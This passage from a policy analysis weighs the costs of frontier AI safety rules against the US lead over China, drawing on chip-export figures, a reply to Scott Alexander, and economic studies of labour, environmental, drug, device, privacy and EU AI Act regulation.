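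Even these older chips matter. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 at the earliest. Actual sales were much lower. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. They have roughly as much computing power as the Institute for Progress expected China's chipmakers to produce in all of 2026, so they alone could halve the projected ratio of 31.

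The US government has since tightened its policy. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres abroad. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

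### What a budget leaves out

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* is a reply to Alexander by the writer Rohit Krishnan (not Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser). He agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with the conclusion. His main objection is that Alexander treats safety work as a separate budget item. Krishnan argues that it also slows people who are not on the safety payroll, because evaluators need engineers' help and managers have to decide what to do about the results. He calls this "coordination friction".

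His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees work in the legal department. That is 2.5% of the staff, but he thinks they slow the business by far more than that. He gives no measurement of this, and he admits that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. A legal department also deals with contracts, lawsuits, privacy and much else, so it is a poor guide to the effect of one law. Alexander had already allowed for some friction by multiplying the cost of testing by ten, so the disagreement is over whether ten is enough.

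Krishnan also worries that more compliance may deter the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire. A reader replied that the strong researchers he knew mostly wanted to build AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. Both claims are anecdotal.

Legal uncertainty is easier to document, although Krishnan's examples come mostly from laws on other subjects, such as discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots. Frontier laws also create some uncertainty. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises even companies that only deploy frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. New York's law is clearer on this point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law exempts companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

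Krishnan's final objection is that rules accumulate. He points to finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks, where sensible precautions created an apparatus that kept growing. But Alexander used the same attacks to argue that because governments overreact after a disaster, a modest rule that prevents one may also prevent much heavier rules later.

The short history of frontier laws gives Krishnan some support. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 left out several of the stricter duties in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. These included safety procedures before training, yearly third-party audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York and Illinois have since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has also adopted the audits. But New York also softened its law, so states have not only added duties.

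Alexander considered what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 1% would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9, while ten that each added 10% would reduce it to 3.9. Accumulating rules is therefore a serious danger if each one is expensive, but not if each costs about as little as Alexander thinks current ones do. Even Krishnan says that most current rules "don't seem to yet" turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI".

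### From money to days

People usually measure the lead in months, so the costs need converting into time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer whose training costs rise by a fraction *c* gets less compute for its money and has to wait until growth makes up the difference. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is ln(1 + *c*) ÷ ln(*g*). For a 2% rise in costs and fivefold growth, the wait is 0.0198 ÷ 1.609 = 0.0123 years, or about four and a half days.

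| Rise in training cost | Setback if compute grows 5-fold a year | Setback if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 2% | 4.5 days | 7.9 days |
| 4% | 8.9 days | 15.6 days |
| 10% | 21.6 days | 38.0 days |

The last column is there because fivefold growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* notes that the training compute of leading models had recently grown more slowly than expected. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Slower growth makes a given cost more damaging because the developer takes longer to make up the loss.

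These setbacks do not accumulate, so a developer that always pays 2% more is always about four and a half days behind where it would have been. But if Krishnan's friction slows the research itself, the delay grows every year. If research ran 2.5% slower, to borrow the Facebook percentage, the developer would lose nine days a year and be a month and a half behind after five years. This is the best reason to take his objection seriously, although nobody seems to have measured how much safety rules slow research.

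A compulsory wait can set a developer back more than either. A developer that must wait 30 days before a training run loses up to 30 days, even if the paperwork is free. With fivefold annual growth, this is as damaging as a 14% rise in training costs. A wait before internal use does similar damage, because AI companies increasingly rely on their own newest models to write code and help with research. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, so a single 30-day wait would use up between a ninth and a sixth of it. A 2% cost would use up about a fortieth at most.

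The full 30 days is an upper limit. A company could apply for approval while still preparing its data, or use the idle chips for other experiments.

A rule that holds back only the public release does less harm to research. The company's staff can use the finished model and start on its successor while customers wait. The company loses revenue and also feedback, since millions of users find faults and uses that its own testers miss. The lost revenue can slow research by shrinking the next training budget. A 5% cut would set the company back about 12 days at fivefold annual growth. It would lose less time if it could borrow or raise money to cover the gap.

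Judging by Krishnan's analysis, a few weeks would matter most if AI began to improve itself while China was close behind. He thinks safety rules would be disastrous in that situation if they meaningfully slowed American companies. He doesn't give much weight to the possibility of AI improving itself without human involvement. Someone who does should care much more about waits before training and internal use than about the cost of compliance.

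### Which duties make a developer wait

The table sorts the duties in force in early December 2026, together with the voluntary American programme, by what they cost.

| Duty | When it applies | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Continuously | Money, plus any wait the company has promised in its framework |
| California: transparency report | Before or at release | Money; a delay to release only if the report is late |
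| California: summary of risks from internal use | Every three months by default | Money |
| California: incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Money, after the event |
| EU: notice of a very large model | Sometimes before training ends | Money |
| EU: evaluation and mitigation of systemic risk | Before and after release | Money; a delay to release if the work runs late |
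| China: registration and content tests | Before public release | Money and a delay to release |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A delay to release, for companies that volunteer |

No law in the table requires official permission before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The EU requires companies to give notice of some large training runs, but they can carry on without waiting for an answer. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a company should estimate its compute before a large training run and notify the Commission if the total will cross the threshold, possibly before training has finished.

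The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes a 24-hour deadline, which puts pressure on staff during a crisis but does not stop work on models. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. They will not delay releases either, although the auditors in Illinois will take up some of the engineers' time.

In California, a long delay would most likely come from a company's own safety framework, which the state can enforce. A company that promised not to use a dangerous model internally until it had certain safeguards would have to wait for them, while a competitor that promised less would not. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

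The European Commission can also act after a model is released. Since August 2026, its enforcement powers have included requesting information, demanding access to models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would cost a company its European sales for as long as it lasted, but the company could keep training models and keep selling elsewhere.

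Proposals now before Congress could change what frontier safety rules cost. OpenAI's September proposal included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", and the delay they cause would depend on what counts as deployment. A 30-day gate would delay sales if deployment means public release, and could also delay research by up to 30 days if it includes use by the company's own researchers.

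## How regulation has affected research spending in other industries

Nobody has measured how much frontier safety rules slow research, but economists have spent decades studying the same question for labour law, pollution control and the approval of medicines. Their results range from large losses to small gains. Much depends on how a rule changes what a company can expect to earn from a new product.

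### How a rule can change research

A company pays for research when it expects the results to earn more than they cost. A rule lowers that return if it makes success more expensive, for example by adding duties as the company grows. It can also take people's time away from research, which is the friction that Krishnan worries about. If a rule requires approval before sale, the company also has to finance itself for longer without revenue. Its patents keep running while it waits, so it permanently loses some of the time when nobody may copy the product.

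Approval also favours companies that have been through it before. This discourages newcomers but may encourage research at established companies, which have more to gain from a new product when fewer rivals can follow them into the market.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. Buyers who can't judge a product may pay more for it once an independent body has tested it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a study famous for criticizing drug regulation, acknowledged in a footnote that official approval could in principle raise demand for new drugs enough to outweigh the cost of complying. Rules can also redirect research. A limit on exhaust fumes gives carmakers a reason to work on cleaner engines, though their engineers may have to drop other work.

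Because of this last effect, more research on the regulated problem does not necessarily mean more research in total. Some studies measure spending while others count patents or new products, and a rule can raise one of these without raising the others.

### French companies with 49 employees

Before 2018, a French company that reached 50 employees took on many new duties, such as creating a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll and setting up a health and safety committee. In *The impact of regulation on innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to estimate how much the duties reduced innovation, measured by patent applications. Their data covered 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007, each with 10 to 100 employees when it entered the sample.

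The share of companies with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, drops just below 50 employees, and then rises again less steeply. Companies just below the threshold might differ from others for reasons unrelated to regulation, so the economists also looked at how patenting changed when demand for a company's exports grew. Among exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents on average. Companies with 45 to 49 employees increased their patenting much less.

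The threshold has such a strong effect because a company that crosses it bears the cost on its whole business. Aghion and colleagues model the duties as a 2.6% tax on all of a company's profits once it reaches the threshold, at about 14 product lines. Adding the fourteenth line brings in one line's profit but costs 2.6% of the profit on all 14, so the gain from that innovation falls by more than a third. In the model, the company cuts its research effort per line by about 60% in response.

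Companies well above the threshold already pay the tax, so they lose only 2.6% of the profit from each new line. Their research effort, as a fraction of an untaxed company's, is (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where τ is the tax rate and η measures how quickly extra research spending runs into diminishing returns. With τ = 0.026 and η = 1.5, this is 0.974² = 0.949, a fall of about 5%. The model also accounts for fewer new companies and for companies that stay small, which brings the loss for the whole economy to 5.7%. This would reduce annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The 2021 working paper put the loss at 5.4%, and people still quote both figures.

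The estimate changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Loss of innovation |
|---|---|
| Published baseline | 5.7% |
| Tax rate at the lower or upper quartile of its estimated range | 1.0% or 10.5% |
| Diminishing returns set in slowly (η = 1.3) or quickly (η = 2) | 9.2% or 2.9% |
| Exporting manufacturers only | 14–15% |
| Separate treatment of radical and incremental innovation | 5.3% |

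The baseline tax rate comes from the difference between how steeply patenting rises with company size below the threshold (1.801) and above it (1.709). That difference, 0.092, is smaller than its own standard error (about 0.11), so chance could easily produce it. There is stronger statistical evidence that companies just below 50 employees respond weakly to export demand. But that result establishes only that the threshold deters the companies next to it, and is little help in estimating how much innovation France loses as a whole.

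One of the working paper's main findings was that the rules reduce only incremental innovation. The abstract of the published article no longer mentions this, but the accepted manuscript keeps it. Among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most, the dip just below 50 employees is barely visible, and the response to export demand is not significantly weaker at that size. Measuring novelty from the text of the patents gives broadly the same result. A company that expects to pay for crossing the threshold has a reason to aim for an invention that will take it far past 50 employees, because growing from 49 to 51 would hardly justify the cost.

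Other studies disagree about whether labour law reduces innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite one in which multinational companies did less radical innovation in countries with strong job protection, but their incremental innovation did not fall. They cite others in which limits on dismissal in American states increased innovation, possibly because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't threaten to fire them. The French estimate also doesn't count any benefits of the duties. In a 2021 article for VoxEU, the three economists wrote that the rules could still bring net benefits if society values job security very highly.

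### Whether rules can pay for themselves

In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that strict environmental rules could make a country's companies more competitive by pushing them to innovate. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation And Innovation*, pointed out that this "Porter hypothesis" could mean at least three things:

- **Narrow:** Some kinds of rules stimulate innovation, namely those that set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it.
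- **Weak:** Rules stimulate research into cheaper ways of complying, but this research may cost companies more than it earns them.
- **Strong:** The shock of a new rule makes companies notice profitable improvements they had missed, so the rule pays for itself even without counting the cleaner air.

Only the strong version would fully answer someone who says that rules harm competitiveness.

Jaffe and Palmer compared spending on pollution control with spending on research in American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to 1991. When an industry's compliance spending rose by 10%, its research spending was about 1.5% higher soon afterwards, but its patents did not change detectably. They considered the effect on research small and could not tell whether the extra money had produced new ideas or merely diverted researchers from more useful work. They also noted that the supply of researchers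 is hard to expand quickly, so more research in one industry may come at the expense of another.

Jaffe and Palmer found that industries did more research when their own spending on pollution control was higher. They got the opposite result when they compared different industries with each other. Industries that spent more on pollution control did less research than others of similar size. This doesn't show that regulation suppresses research, because industries with heavy pollution costs tend to be low-tech and would probably do less research than computer makers under any rules. Claims of greater innovation in lightly regulated industries or countries often rest on this misleading kind of comparison.

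The effect also varied widely between industries. In a third of them, research rose significantly with compliance costs on both measures that Jaffe and Palmer tried, but makers of fabricated metal products did significantly less research as their compliance costs rose. Companies may hold back if they fear that regulators will tighten a standard as soon as someone finds a cheaper way to meet it.

*The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of the research, found that environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses were small compared with the general trends in production. The rules did lead to innovation in clean technology, which supports the weak version of Porter's hypothesis. But the benefits did not seem large enough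 to cover the regulated companies' costs, which counts against the strong version.

Some rules seem to have cost companies very little. OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* summarises a study, co-written by Dechezleprêtre, of Europe's market in carbon permits. The scheme cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and its effects on companies' economic performance were either insignificant or positive. A permit market lets companies choose how to cut emissions, as Porter recommended. But design is only part of the explanation. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists 12 conditions that affect the outcome, not all of which governments control.

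### Approval of new medicines

Drug approval is a closer precedent for testing AI models before release. Before 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could keep a drug off the market if its manufacturer had not shown it to be safe, but the agency had at most 180 days to decide. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required proof that a drug worked, gave the FDA authority over clinical trials, and removed its deadline.

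According to Peltzman, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a formula that nobody has marketed before. To estimate the law's effect, he used data from before 1963 to build a model that predicted introductions from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the entire decline to the law. He calculated that patients lost far more by missing out on good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

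Peltzman's model is weaker evidence than the raw numbers. He fitted it to only 15 years of data, and drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which he attributed to ordinary market cycles. The thalidomide disaster of 1961 and 1962, in which a sedative caused birth defects in Europe, helped get the law passed, but it might have made drug companies and doctors more cautious even without the law.

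A comparison with Britain helps with this problem, because the disaster affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of more than half in the ratio. Peltzman thought this understated the effect, because companies that sold drugs in Britain usually wanted to sell them in America too and might drop a drug if American approval cost too much. But the figures count drugs by where they went on sale, not where companies invented them, so they don't show that the American industry lost ground to foreign competitors.

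Peltzman left the law's effects on drug safety out of this calculation. He also could not separate the cost of proving that a drug works from the cost of giving the regulator no deadline. An AI law could require similar proof and still set a deadline for the regulator.

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) examined the effects of a more recent change. In 2017 Congress renewed a law on the fees that makers of generic drugs pay, and made it easier to bring these copies of existing medicines to market. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan found that this kind of deregulation discourages innovation because inventors earn less when copies arrive sooner, although patients gain more from the lower prices than they lose. A rule that slows copying can therefore encourage research, even if it is bad for consumers overall.

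Mulligan also studied the approval of Covid-19 vaccines. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, he estimated that a half-year delay cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though regulators had speeded up the process. The delay cost so much because people were dying of a disease the vaccines could prevent. The cost of a delay depends on how urgently the public needs the product, and few products have ever been as urgent as these vaccines.

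### Approval of medical devices

New medical devices vary more than drugs do, and regulators often have no established way to test them. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer than the next company with a similar product, which implies a wait of about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that the extra delay cost at least 7% of the total spent bringing such a device to market, or about $6.7 million of an average $94 million, according to Fierce Biotech's report on the study.

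The delay also affected which companies went first. Stern's study, as quoted in Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, found that companies short of money were 25–52% less common among the pioneers than among the followers. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. She attributed the delay mainly to uncertainty about what the regulator would require, so part of it was avoidable without lowering the standard.

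*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studies what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for medical devices, which it divides into three classes. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence and approval, which costs $75 million on average. For Class II, the company typically has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which on average costs $24 million and takes ten months. Class I generally requires only registration. Both cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had an interest in reporting high costs.

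The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. Rogers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in these devices with the change over the same period in similar devices whose class stayed the same or changed later. After a move from Class III to Class II, patents and applications to the FDA rose by 140–315% relative to the comparison group, and the number of companies entering the industry with their first device rose by 600%. Moves from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents, but the number of new companies still rose by 72%. The gains in innovation were largest among small companies with little experience of the FDA.

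Serious injuries and malfunctions did not increase significantly after the moves to Class II, and they fell after the moves to Class I. Rogers attributes the fall partly to lawsuits. Companies could cite FDA review of a device as a defence in court, and they lost that defence when the review ended. The safety gains came mostly from larger companies, which fits this explanation because a small company can escape a huge claim by going bankrupt.

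These are the largest effects in any of the studies here, but they apply only to established devices such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing. The FDA had years of evidence about how these products failed before it relaxed the rules. Rogers warns that relaxing rules earlier, while companies are still discovering what can go wrong, may increase both innovation and risk.

The benefits of testing can also outweigh its drawbacks. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town 2020) compares the United States with the European Union, which required less testing of medical devices. The stricter American tests made entry slower and more expensive, but buyers learned from them which devices were good. In the study's economic model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that would maximize total benefit to buyers and sellers, and Europe would have gained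 from more testing. This contradicts Peltzman's verdict on approval more than it does Rogers, who accepts that the case for reviewing new high-risk products is strong.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The French result is the hardest to apply because it concerns companies with about 50 employees, whereas the heavier duties in American frontier laws begin at $500 million in revenue. A developer just below that line has little reason to stay there, since even the highest estimate of the cost of paperwork under New York's law was about 0.6% of revenue at the threshold. Staying below the compute threshold would be easier, because a developer chooses the size of its training runs. But frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, so a developer that never exceeded 10^26 operations would soon have a much weaker model than its competitors.

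In the French model, regulation also works as a tax that rises with profit, so it reduces research even at companies far above the threshold. A safety framework or an audit is closer to a fixed cost. It might keep a company out of the market, but it hardly changes how much an additional research project is worth to a company already in it. The Future Society's estimates fit this description, since compliance costs were a much smaller share of the investment in larger models.

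Suppose frontier rules nevertheless took 1% of the profit from every new model. With η = 1.5, the formula above implies that research would fall by about 2%. Aghion and colleagues note that studies of very large American companies imply η = 2, which would halve the fall to 1%. If progress slowed in proportion, a developer would lose about four days a year. This calculation applies a model of small French companies far outside its original setting, but it suggests that 5.7% is the wrong figure to quote against a law that costs developers a fraction of a percent.

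Pollution control is a better guide to where the research would go. Developers required to test for dangerous capabilities will probably spend more on testing and safeguards. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so some of this work would displace other projects, as Jaffe and Palmer feared. Developers may not recover much of the cost from customers, because a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon mostly protects people who will never buy the model. A hospital, by contrast, benefits directly from knowing that a device works, so approval is less likely to create demand for AI than for medicines or devices.

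The evidence on medicines and devices is mainly relevant to proposals to require official approval, since the American states let developers release a model without it. Stern found that pioneers faced an extra delay of 7.2 months. A delay of that length would use up most or all of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks claimed, if it held up research as well as sales. Even a delay to sales alone would be expensive. Stern calculated that 7.2 months was 16–21% of a pioneering device's period of market exclusivity, which implies that exclusivity lasts roughly three to four years. Frontier developers recoup much of their investment within a few months of release, so an equally long delay would be far more damaging to them if competitors were free to go ahead.

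A fixed deadline and published test criteria would avoid much of this. The 1962 drug law removed the FDA's deadline, and the pioneers in Stern's study waited longer because nobody had settled what they needed to prove. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 at least prevents an open-ended wait. Like the FDA with contact lenses, regulators could also relax particular tests as they learn how models fail. However, frontier models are still at the stage where Rogers thinks relaxation is risky.

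Approval rules for devices hurt small, inexperienced companies most. Frontier AI laws place few duties on such companies, and most of the burden falls on developers with the money and legal staff to handle it. A start-up that hoped to train a frontier model would still have to plan for the rules, although it probably couldn't afford the chips.

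## What privacy law and the EU AI Act did to investment

The studies closest to AI come from Europe, which began enforcing a strict privacy law in 2018 and proposed a comprehensive AI law in 2021. Most cover venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for shares, so they bear on the competitiveness objection's claim that regulation drives capital abroad.

Several studies use difference-in-differences, the method Rogers applied to medical devices. Suppose investors made 100 deals a month in Europe before a law and 90 after it, while American deals rose from 200 to 220. Europe ended at 0.90 times its old level and the United States at 1.10 times, so the estimated effect is 0.90 ÷ 1.10 − 1, a fall of 18%. Europe would have had 110 deals if it had kept pace with America, so the estimated loss is 20 deals a month, of which ten are an actual decline and ten are missing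 growth. The method assumes that deals in both places would have changed by the same percentage without the law, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that drove them apart, such as an American boom.

### American investors after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016 and enforced from May 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied 97,717 venture deals from 2014 to 2019 in 24 European countries, including Britain, and in every American state. The table gives the falls after enforcement began, calculated from their estimates. Each fall is for deals in European start-ups, relative to the equivalent deals in American ones.

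| Deals in European start-ups | Fall in number | Fall in money |
|---|---|---|
| Led by an American investor | 21% | 13% |
| American investors only | 19% | 15% |
| Led by a European investor | 13% (weak evidence) | 4.5% (weak evidence) |
| European investors only | 9% | 6% |
| American-led, start-up relies on data | 25% | not estimated |
| American-led, other start-ups | 15% | not estimated |
| American-led, start-up new to venture capital | 23% | not estimated |
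| American-led, investor had led an earlier round | 16% | not estimated |

American investors withdrew most, but Europeans also pulled back. Deals with only European investors fell 9%, a decline that is significant at the usual 5% level. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), NBER's summary of the paper it published, reports no statistically significant decline among European investors, which is true of the deals they led but not of the deals with only European investors.

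Jia and colleagues think uncertainty explains much of the pattern. Courts had not yet interpreted the GDPR's broad principles, and the large platforms that many start-ups relied on announced their compliance plans only around the deadline. An investor in California would find it harder than one in Paris to judge whether a French start-up was within the law. After enforcement began, the distance between start-ups and their lead investors shrank by 14%. Americans also joined more deals as junior partners, and the chance that a European deal combined American and European investors rose by about 37%.

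The effect faded as investors learned. The number of deals involving Americans was down by as much as 26% in the first ten months, but by only about 15% at the end of 2019, when the data end. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) presents a 26% fall as the law's effect up to the present, which these results do not support.

The choice of comparison groups could bias both estimates. The 21% figure compares American-led deals in Europe with European-led deals in America, so it also reflects any change in European investors' interest in American companies. The 19% figure compares American investors' deals in Europe with their deals at home. If an investor moves one deal from Berlin to Boston, the European count falls and the American count rises, so the method counts the move twice. But the GDPR also applies to American companies with European customers, which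 would make both estimates too small.

The paper's estimate that about $1.6 billion a year was lost is less certain than its estimate for the number of deals. Jia and colleagues started from the $55 million a month that deals with at least one American investor brought to the average European country. They took 10% of that, the estimated drop, and multiplied it by 24 countries and 12 months. But the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from roughly zero to 19%, so the annual loss could be between almost nothing and about $3.1 billion. About a third of the deals in the sample also had no recorded amount.

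The gap between start-ups that rely on data and other start-ups is also uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, the gap is about as large as its standard error, so chance could explain it. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in the current version of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, test this gap directly with a triple difference. They compare industries more exposed to data rules with those less exposed, within Europe and within the United States, and subtract one gap from the other. The effect of a shock that hit all European start-ups equally, such as Brexit, would cancel out.

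They find that financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries, relative to the rest. That is better evidence that the GDPR itself was responsible, although a boom limited to American data companies could produce the same result. An earlier estimate by members of the same group, described in Competition Policy International, put the fall in deals from foreign investors at 22.2%. The two figures are close, but they come from overlapping authors who used similar data, so neither independently confirms the other.

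The GDPR therefore probably pushed some foreign capital out of European start-ups, at least for a year or two. How far this applies to frontier AI depends on why investors pulled back. Frontier developers raise money from a few very large investors, who can afford lawyers to read a statute. New start-ups that distant investors barely knew suffered most under the GDPR, and American frontier laws largely spare such companies. Vague standards could still deter investors in a company of any size.

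### After the Commission proposed the AI Act

Counting new companies is a more direct way to look for an effect of AI regulation. A university thesis used Crunchbase records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023 to compare the EU with the United States before and after April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It found that significantly fewer start-ups were founded in the EU relative to the United States after the proposal. The result held up in several further checks, including one that added the rest of the world. The GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect in the same data. Theses do not go through a journal's peer review, and there is a serious rival explanation for this one's result.

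OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so about 13 of the 32 months after the proposal fall within the boom that followed. If American founders and investors responded faster than Europeans, the gap would have widened even without the Act. Dropping every start-up founded after November 2022 would be a good test, because ChatGPT cannot explain a gap that had already opened by then. That test would not rule out other causes, such as the jump in European energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Founders may also have changed how they described their companies. After ChatGPT, American start-ups had good reason to call themselves AI companies, while European ones had to consider a new law first.

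To cause a large fall in AI start-ups of all kinds, the proposal would also have had to deter many founders whose products it hardly affected. According to Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, its main requirements applied to "high-risk" products, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The proposal did not count general-purpose models as high-risk. Founders outside the high-risk category might still have been deterred if they misunderstood the rules or expected Parliament to widen them. But moving to America would not have helped a founder who wanted European customers, because the requirements apply to products sold in the EU wherever the seller is based.

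Healthcare is a better test because many medical products count as high-risk. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined six years of data on AI-enabled medical devices from before and after the announcement. It found no sustained, statistically significant change in the number of approvals or new patent filings.

The study's result for venture funding is less clear. The OECD data, which appear to be the study's funding figures, were the exception to the general finding, with different averages for EU and non-EU countries. But this comparison is only descriptive. European healthcare start-ups raised less than American ones long before anyone proposed an AI law, so a difference in averages does not show that the gap grew.

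The lack of a significant change in approvals is only partly reassuring, because a small sample can miss a real effect. Medical devices in the EU also come under separate regulations, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes. The main one began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so any before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of both. Companies also did not yet have to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties. COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical equipment, predicted that the Act would raise already high compliance costs by 30–40% and that European patients would wait three times as long as Americans for AI devices. A study of the announcement cannot refute that forecast, which is about what happens once the duties apply.

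The GDPR's history suggests that investors' reaction to an announcement is a weak test of a law's effect on investment. Jia and colleagues found no significant response when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, only when enforcement began two years later. The AI Act was even further from enforcement in 2021, when investors had only a proposal that Parliament and the member states could still rewrite.

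Share prices react sooner because traders try to price in future rules as soon as they hear of them. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an event study published by the International Monetary Fund, examines how share prices moved around the April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. It reports that companies with a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns. Traders may have expected companies that knew European regulators to gain on those that didn't, much as drug approval favours companies that have been through it before. The result compares companies with each other, so it doesn't show that the proposal made the industry more valuable.

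Italy's data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT on March 31, 2023. Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni compared Italian companies with matched companies elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italian ones most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary by the research centre of the asset manager Mirova. Those companies had lost a tool that their competitors could still use. A rule that kept a model off the market in only one country might do similar damage, but publishing a safety framework takes nothing away from a developer's customers.

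Uncertainty about future rules has its own cost. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Shen (2025) measured how much executives and analysts discussed AI on conference calls. He argues that regulatory uncertainty raises the return investors demand from companies exposed to AI, making it more expensive for those companies to raise money, while the opportunity AI brings lowers it. A clear law could reduce the cost of this uncertainty, but a long political fight over whether to have one could increase it even if no law passed.

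### Surveys of start-ups and managers

Critics of the AI Act often cite the *AI Act Impact Survey* (December 2022), which AI industry associations, including Hub France IA and its German counterpart, KI Bundesverband, helped publish. It covered 113 AI start-ups based in the EU and some venture capital firms. Half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving Europe. Of the venture firms, 73% expected the Act to make European start-ups less competitive. According to the newsletter The AI Man, the sample included only 15 venture firms, so the 73% would be 11 of them.

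That last figure is one of the few that address the claim about companies moving abroad. It reflects what founders were considering while legislators were still writing the law, and founders have an obvious reason to threaten to leave. KI Bundesverband used the survey to argue that Europe was voluntarily limiting its ability to innovate and should provide substantial support if it went ahead with the law.

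The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, sponsored a later survey, which Jones (2025) covered for Semafor in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. In that survey, nearly 60% of small European technology companies had product delays because of regulation, compared with 44% of small American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, largely because of rules on data and safety checks.

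The United States had no comprehensive AI law, yet almost half of its small companies also reported delays, so European AI rules cannot explain most of the 60% reported in Europe. The remaining gap of about 16 percentage points could reflect the GDPR, the AI Act or a greater readiness to blame regulators. The survey also didn't measure how long the delays lasted, so it counts a one-week delay the same as a one-year delay.

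Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb avoided some of these problems by running an experiment. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), they surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States and randomly assigned them to read about different proposed AI regulations. The groups' prior views on regulation should therefore differ only by chance, so any larger difference in their answers comes from what they read.

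Managers who read about regulation considered safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency more important and were less willing to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on training employees and buying AI software. *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* (Larsen and Lee, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between attention to ethics and the spread of AI.

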